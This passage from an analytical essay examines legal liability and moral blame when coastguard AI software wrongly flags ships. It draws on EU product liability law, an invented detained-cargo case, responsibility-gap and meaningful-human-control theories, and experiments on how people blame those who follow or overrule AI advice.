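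A state that wrongfully boards a ship is liable to the flag state, whether the decision rested on the officer's judgment or the machine's score. The distinction matters more to the officer, who could argue that supervisors were at fault if they treated the score as binding and disciplined people who overruled it.

### What a software maker is liable for

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a revised directive on defective products into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It will apply to products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software as a product, and its thirteenth recital counts developers, including those of AI systems, as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the evidence is too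 technical for a claimant to prove a likely defect, a court can presume the defect.

Suppose a ferry's manoeuvring aid recommends a violent turn because of a programming error, the officer approves it, and a passenger breaks an arm. Under the directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability, so the manufacturer could not pay the passenger less by blaming the officer. It might later be able to recover part of the compensation from the ferry company.

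The passenger would still have to show that the product was defective, and a wrong alert does not necessarily mean that it was. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A detector that produces 100 false alerts a month, as its manual says it will, may be working as designed. A hidden fault that makes the detector confuse two ships is easier to call a defect.

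Many maritime losses fall outside the directive. The European Parliament's summary notes that only natural persons can claim, which excludes shipping companies and most cargo owners. The 2022 proposal, quoted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, left out property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the final directive kept that exclusion. The directive does not cover purely financial losses either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

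For these other losses, a claimant has to use contract law or national rules on negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers are divided on whether to bring such rules back.

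### A wrong flag and a spoiled cargo

An invented case illustrates how these rules fit together. A foreign ship is carrying bananas 100 miles off the coast of an EU country. The coastguard's software confuses its registration number with that of a ship scrapped two years ago, and reports that the foreign ship may have no nationality. The officer on watch approves the alert without opening the online register, which would have shown the mistake. A boarding team finds valid papers within an hour, but the commander still orders the ship into port until the software's supplier can explain the alert, which takes four days. The owner loses $100,000 in hire, and bananas worth $800,000 spoil.

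The strongest claim is against the state. Article 110 lists suspected lack of nationality as a ground for boarding, so the boarding may have been lawful, although a tribunal might ask why nobody checked the register first. Article 110(3) requires compensation in either case, because the suspicion was false and the ship had done nothing to cause it. But the boarding took only an hour and probably cost little. Most of the loss came from the four days in port, when the state no longer had any reason to suspect the ship. That detention breached the freedom of navigation, and the state would owe compensation under general international law even though the software still showed a red flag.

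The flag state could claim the full $900,000, since the *Saiga* award covered cargo as well as the ship. It would have to show that the detention caused the loss. The coastal state might reply that the fruit was already overripe, or that the ship's refrigeration had failed. But nobody can force a flag state to bring the claim, and the fruit company cannot normally bring its own case to ITLOS. The company may have to sue the coastguard in a national court, where it would probably need to prove fault.

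A claim against the officer personally would be much weaker. The fruit company could probably show that a competent officer would have opened the register, but it would also have to show that not opening it caused the bananas to spoil. The officer could answer that the papers had cleared the ship within an hour and that the later loss resulted from the commander's order. In many countries the company would have to sue the state instead of the officer or the commander, though both might face discipline.

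The commander is harder to defend than the officer, who at least acted on an alert that nothing on the screen contradicted. The commander had the ship's valid papers. The machine's advice would hurt the commander's case, because it would show that the coastguard had held a ship based on an alert it already knew was wrong or could not explain.

The fruit company could also sue the shipowner for failing to deliver the bananas in good condition. Under the Hague-Visby Rules, which govern many contracts for carrying goods by sea, a carrier is generally not liable for loss caused by government detention. The shipowner would lose this protection if the crew had caused the false alert by typing the wrong number into the AIS, or had let the refrigeration fail. The typing error might also weaken the claim against the state, which could argue that the ship had given it reason for suspicion.

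The software maker caused the original error but would probably owe the fruit company nothing under the product liability directive, because the claimant is a company and the bananas were commercial property. The coastguard could sue the maker for breach of contract if the contract promised that the software would match registration numbers correctly. Such contracts often cap the supplier's liability, so the state might recover only a small part of the $900,000.

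If a sailor had broken a leg while the boarding team came aboard, the maker could face a claim, because a sailor is a natural person and a broken leg is a listed type of damage. Causation would be the hardest thing to prove. The maker could argue that a boarding officer's clumsiness caused the fall, not the mistaken number. The sailor would reply that nobody would have boarded the ship without the mistake.

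## Is it fair to blame the officer who approved?

A court can decide who pays for a wrong alert without deciding who is to blame. An officer who approves an alert puts their name to a decision that others have largely shaped. Developers chose what the software looks for, and a manager set the alert threshold and the number of staff on watch.

Suppose jamming sets off 100 flags in an eight-hour shift. The officer approves all of them, which adds the ships to the list patrols use to choose which vessels to stop. A patrol boards one, and a sailor breaks a leg in the confusion. The ship was harmless, and jamming had blocked its AIS signal. Each check takes 15 minutes, so the officer could have checked at most 32 of the 100 ships. The screen offered only two buttons, "approve" and "dismiss".

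### When nobody had control

People usually hold the operator of a machine responsible if it works as specified, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this is normally fair because operators know from the manual how the machine will behave, which gives them control over it. They accept responsibility for the results when they switch it on.

This arrangement fails for machines that keep learning while in use, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. If the executive misses an important meeting as a result, nobody deserves the blame, because nobody had enough control over the lift. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

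Having an officer approve every output does not necessarily close the responsibility gap. Matthias considers this solution for software that diagnoses lung cancer, and rejects it because developers built the software for places with no expert to check it. Commands use ranking software for a similar reason, since they have too few officers to look at every ship. For at least 68 of the 100 flags, the officer's approval closes the gap only formally.

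But the responsibility gap is probably narrower at sea than Matthias's argument suggests. Many detectors follow fixed rules or stop learning before a command installs them. A command can therefore measure how many innocent ships the software flags, even though nobody can predict which one it will flag next. Matthias says such statistics don't settle who is responsible, because they can't rule out a particular error. But a commander who knows that most flags are false during jamming, and still lets patrols act on unchecked ones, knows enough to share the blame when a patrol wrongly boards a ship.

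### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only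 the pilot can be found to have failed.

The officer with 100 flags is in a similar position. If the manual warns that the software produces many false alerts, an inquiry may conclude that the software worked as designed and that the officer failed to check the alert.

Elish does not expect operators to be blamed after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain. Nearly two years passed before the accidents became public, and by then investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Blame is more likely to fall on operators straight after a well-publicised accident, especially if they knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. An officer who sees flags arriving faster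 than anyone could check them is in that position.

The idea is a good reason to ask who else had control, but it doesn't show how much blame the officer should still bear. Elish accepts that the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made the 1979 accident worse, even though their control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know.

### Meaningful human control

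Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person's presence is not enough to put a system under human control. The system must meet two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. The philosophers give the example of software that distinguished wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. The flags in the jamming example fail for the same reason. The command wants to find ships that threaten cables, but the software responds to missing radio signals, and jamming also silences innocent ships.

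Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the developers know that jamming confuses the detector but assume that officers will remove the errors, while the officers know they will answer for their approvals but believe that the software already allows for jamming. Nobody then meets the condition, so the system is outside meaningful human control even though an officer approved every flag.

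This is the most practical of the three accounts because it identifies what to fix. The developers' knowledge has to reach someone who will answer for the result. The account is less helpful for dividing blame, because one well-informed commander could satisfy the tracing condition even if the officer at the desk understood nothing about the software.

### Duty without the means to carry it out

For ships under the MASS Code, da Luz thinks the danger is more a capability gap than a responsibility gap. The Code always provides for a responsible master, but the master may lack the information, time or authority to carry out the duty, or have no means of intervening. For example, the law of the sea requires masters to help people in danger, but a master on shore cannot pull anyone from the water if the ship's rescue equipment needs a crew to work it.

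Da Luz divides the problem into four parts, which also apply to the officer's desk:

- Information: did the officer see a map of the jamming, or only each ship's name and score?
- Time: 100 flags in eight hours leave less than five minutes for each.
- Organisation: could the officer call in a colleague, or suspend the list?
- Evidence: would the records show afterwards whether the officer could realistically have done better?

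gCaptain calls the master's ability to intervene "a hard condition" of the Code. That is too strong for a voluntary code, and no equivalent covers officers who rank other people's ships. But a command can look for a capability gap before anyone gets hurt, by comparing the number of flags with the hours available to check them. Da Luz is writing about operational responsibility and does not offer a theory of blame. Still, it is hard to justify blaming someone for failing to do what their employer made impossible.

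### What an officer accepts

One reply is that officers accept command knowing its limits. Crews have always been small and equipment has always failed, and a master who takes charge of a ship anyway has agreed to answer for it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give this reply some support by arguing that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do their duty. A pilot who neglects that check and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible because of the earlier failure, much as a drunk driver is responsible for having chosen to drink. By the same reasoning, an officer who has worked at the desk for a year and knows that busy shifts are unmanageable should have reported it. But the philosophers also expect designers to make such checks possible. A junior officer whose command has never measured the software's accuracy cannot have knowingly accepted its error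 rate.

Another reply is that spreading blame among developers, managers and officers makes each of them less careful. Skitka found that students who off-loaded responsibility made more errors, which supports this. But Mosier and colleagues found that pilots made fewer errors if they felt accountable, while holding them accountable made no clear difference. Feeling responsible may therefore help more than the threat of blame. Even a vigilant officer, however, could not complete 25 hours of checks in an eight-hour shift.

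It is fair to blame the officer for the things they did control. They could choose which ships to check first, tell a supervisor that the list was too long to check, and warn the patrols that most of the ships were unchecked. Letting the patrols believe that someone had looked at all 100 ships resembles the false report on the *Royal Majesty*, whose second officer said he had seen a buoy when he had not. An officer who gave those warnings and was told to keep approving deserves little blame for the boarding.

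### How people share out blame

Experiments suggest that other people may judge the officer more harshly than this. For *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues described to 250 people a crash in which a car that had been driving itself for a long time suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver failed to. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the car about 65 points less responsibility than the driver, and its manufacturer about 56 points less.

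Some participants read that the driver had been distracted. They recognised that this driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they did not shift any blame to the manufacturer. They also blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read the news. An officer who loses concentration on a quiet watch may therefore get little sympathy, even though this is a well-known human weakness when supervising a machine.

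People may also blame someone more for a mistake when that person worked with a machine rather than a colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants, who read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story didn't show which member had caused it. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. They seemed to regard the AI as less free than a person to act on its own.

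The stories presented the human and the AI as teammates, whereas an officer formally supervises the software, which would probably increase the human's share of the blame. However, the researchers did not preregister the studies, and rating an imagined mistake at a bank is very different from judging a real boarding.

Following a machine's advice may also excuse someone slightly less than following a person's. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants shifted only two or three points more responsibility to human advisers than to AI advisers. They punished people who had followed human advice just as much as those who had followed AI advice.

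### Rejecting advice that was right

For an officer deciding whether to overrule an alert, it matters which mistake would attract more blame. The closest evidence comes from medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. In a case of missed brain bleeding, just over 56 percent sided with the patient when no AI was involved. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

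In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received treatment advice from an AI. The AI recommended either the usual dose of a cancer drug or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors.

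| American ratings of the doctor | Followed the AI | Rejected the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the usual dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Gave an unusual dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For the same dose, following the AI improved the rating by 0.42 points. Giving the usual dose improved it by 0.29, whether or not the doctor had followed the AI. A doctor who rejected advice to give the usual dose lost both advantages and got the lowest rating. When the AI advised an unusual dose, the two advantages nearly cancelled out, and Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting the advice. The German doctors, whose profession supplies the experts in German malpractice cases, also rated it less reasonable to reject usual-dose advice than to accept it.

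Following an algorithm's advice gave judges no such protection in a different experiment. For *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024), about 2,800 Americans read about a judge who released a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed the judge 9 percent more if an algorithm had recommended release, and 6 percent more if it had recommended prison, than if the judge had received no advice. The difference between those two figures was not statistically significant, and neither increase appeared in a second experiment. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had recommended release, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge.

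The public may expect a judge to decide independently and a radiologist to use every available tool. It is unclear which a coastguard officer resembles more, and nobody seems to have run such an experiment on ships. In the brain scan experiment, the radiologist always missed a real problem, so the results show how jurors judge a missed threat but not how they would judge someone who approved a false alert and sent armed people aboard an innocent ship.

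### The pressure to approve

If officers expect to be judged like the radiologist, they have a reason to approve doubtful alerts. In the month of 109 flags described earlier, the odds that a flag was right were about 1 to 11. An officer who wanted only to avoid blame would approve such a flag if dismissing a real threat would bring more than 11 times as much blame as approving a false one. It is easy to imagine a difference that large when approving a false flag only wastes a patrol and dismissing a real threat might lead to a severed cable.

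The same officer would have little reason to look for ships that the software had missed. The jurors were more lenient when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, so an officer might feel safest agreeing with the software whether or not it raised an alert. That would encourage commission errors as well as omission errors.

There is some evidence of such pressure outside the laboratory. A study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, cited by Ozer and colleagues, found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely in borderline cases. Albright suspects that judges expected some of the blame to fall on the recommendation if they were wrong. The experiment by Ozer and colleagues suggests that the public would still have blamed the judges, but officers act on the blame they expect.

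Officers also face pressure to dismiss alerts, because false approvals come to light quickly, while most dismissed threats never do. An officer whose commander complains about every wasted patrol may become too ready to dismiss alerts. The pressure to approve is likely to be strongest after a well-known failure to stop a ship.

### Sharing responsibility before something goes wrong

Adding a second signature doesn't necessarily add any control over the decision. A supervisor who countersigned all 100 flags would also need 25 hours to check them. Having each person sign for something different would be more useful. The officer could sign for the ships they had checked, and the patrol's commander could sign for the decision to stop a ship, after seeing whether anyone had checked it.

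Whoever sets the threshold should also answer for the workload. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.28 standard deviations raises the time needed to check every flag from 27 hours a month to more than 250. Unless the command adds staff, officers will not check most of the flags. A command could require whoever changes the threshold to sign a forecast of the flags per shift and the hours needed to check them. This would help meet the tracing condition, because the person who understood the threshold's effect would also answer for it. Nobody can predict every wave of jamming, so the forecast would need a limit, such as suspending the list when flags exceed twice the expected number.

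A record of what the officer could see would help others judge the decision fairly. A four-second approval looks damning on its own, but less so if the log also shows that 70 other flags were waiting and there was no radar picture on the screen. The record should also include the software's known error rate. In the brain scan experiment, when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear was wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

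*Augmentation or erosion?* supports a proposal that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a machine's recommendation, giving a reason other than that the machine made it. Writing 100 such reasons would take up much of the officer's shift. Pressing a third button marked "not checked" would take a second, and the patrol would have known that the officer had not checked the alert, which was the information it most needed.

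An officer's first judgement is also worth recording. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors in which a radiologist again missed bleeding that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also examined it beforehand and made the same mistake. Officers could therefore face less risk in disagreeing with the software if its answer were hidden until they had recorded their own.

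Commands could go further and promise not to discipline an officer who dismissed an alert after checking a separate source, even if the ship later turned out to be a threat. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* calls on medical societies to write guidelines on when a person may justifiably overrule an AI. A coastguard guideline might let officers dismiss an alert for AIS silence if jamming is under way and coastal radar shows the ship on an ordinary course. Officers who approve an alert after the same kind of check need equal protection, or dismissing alerts would be safer for them. A command's promise would not bind a court or a newspaper, but a guideline written before an accident would give both a standard that did not depend on hindsight.
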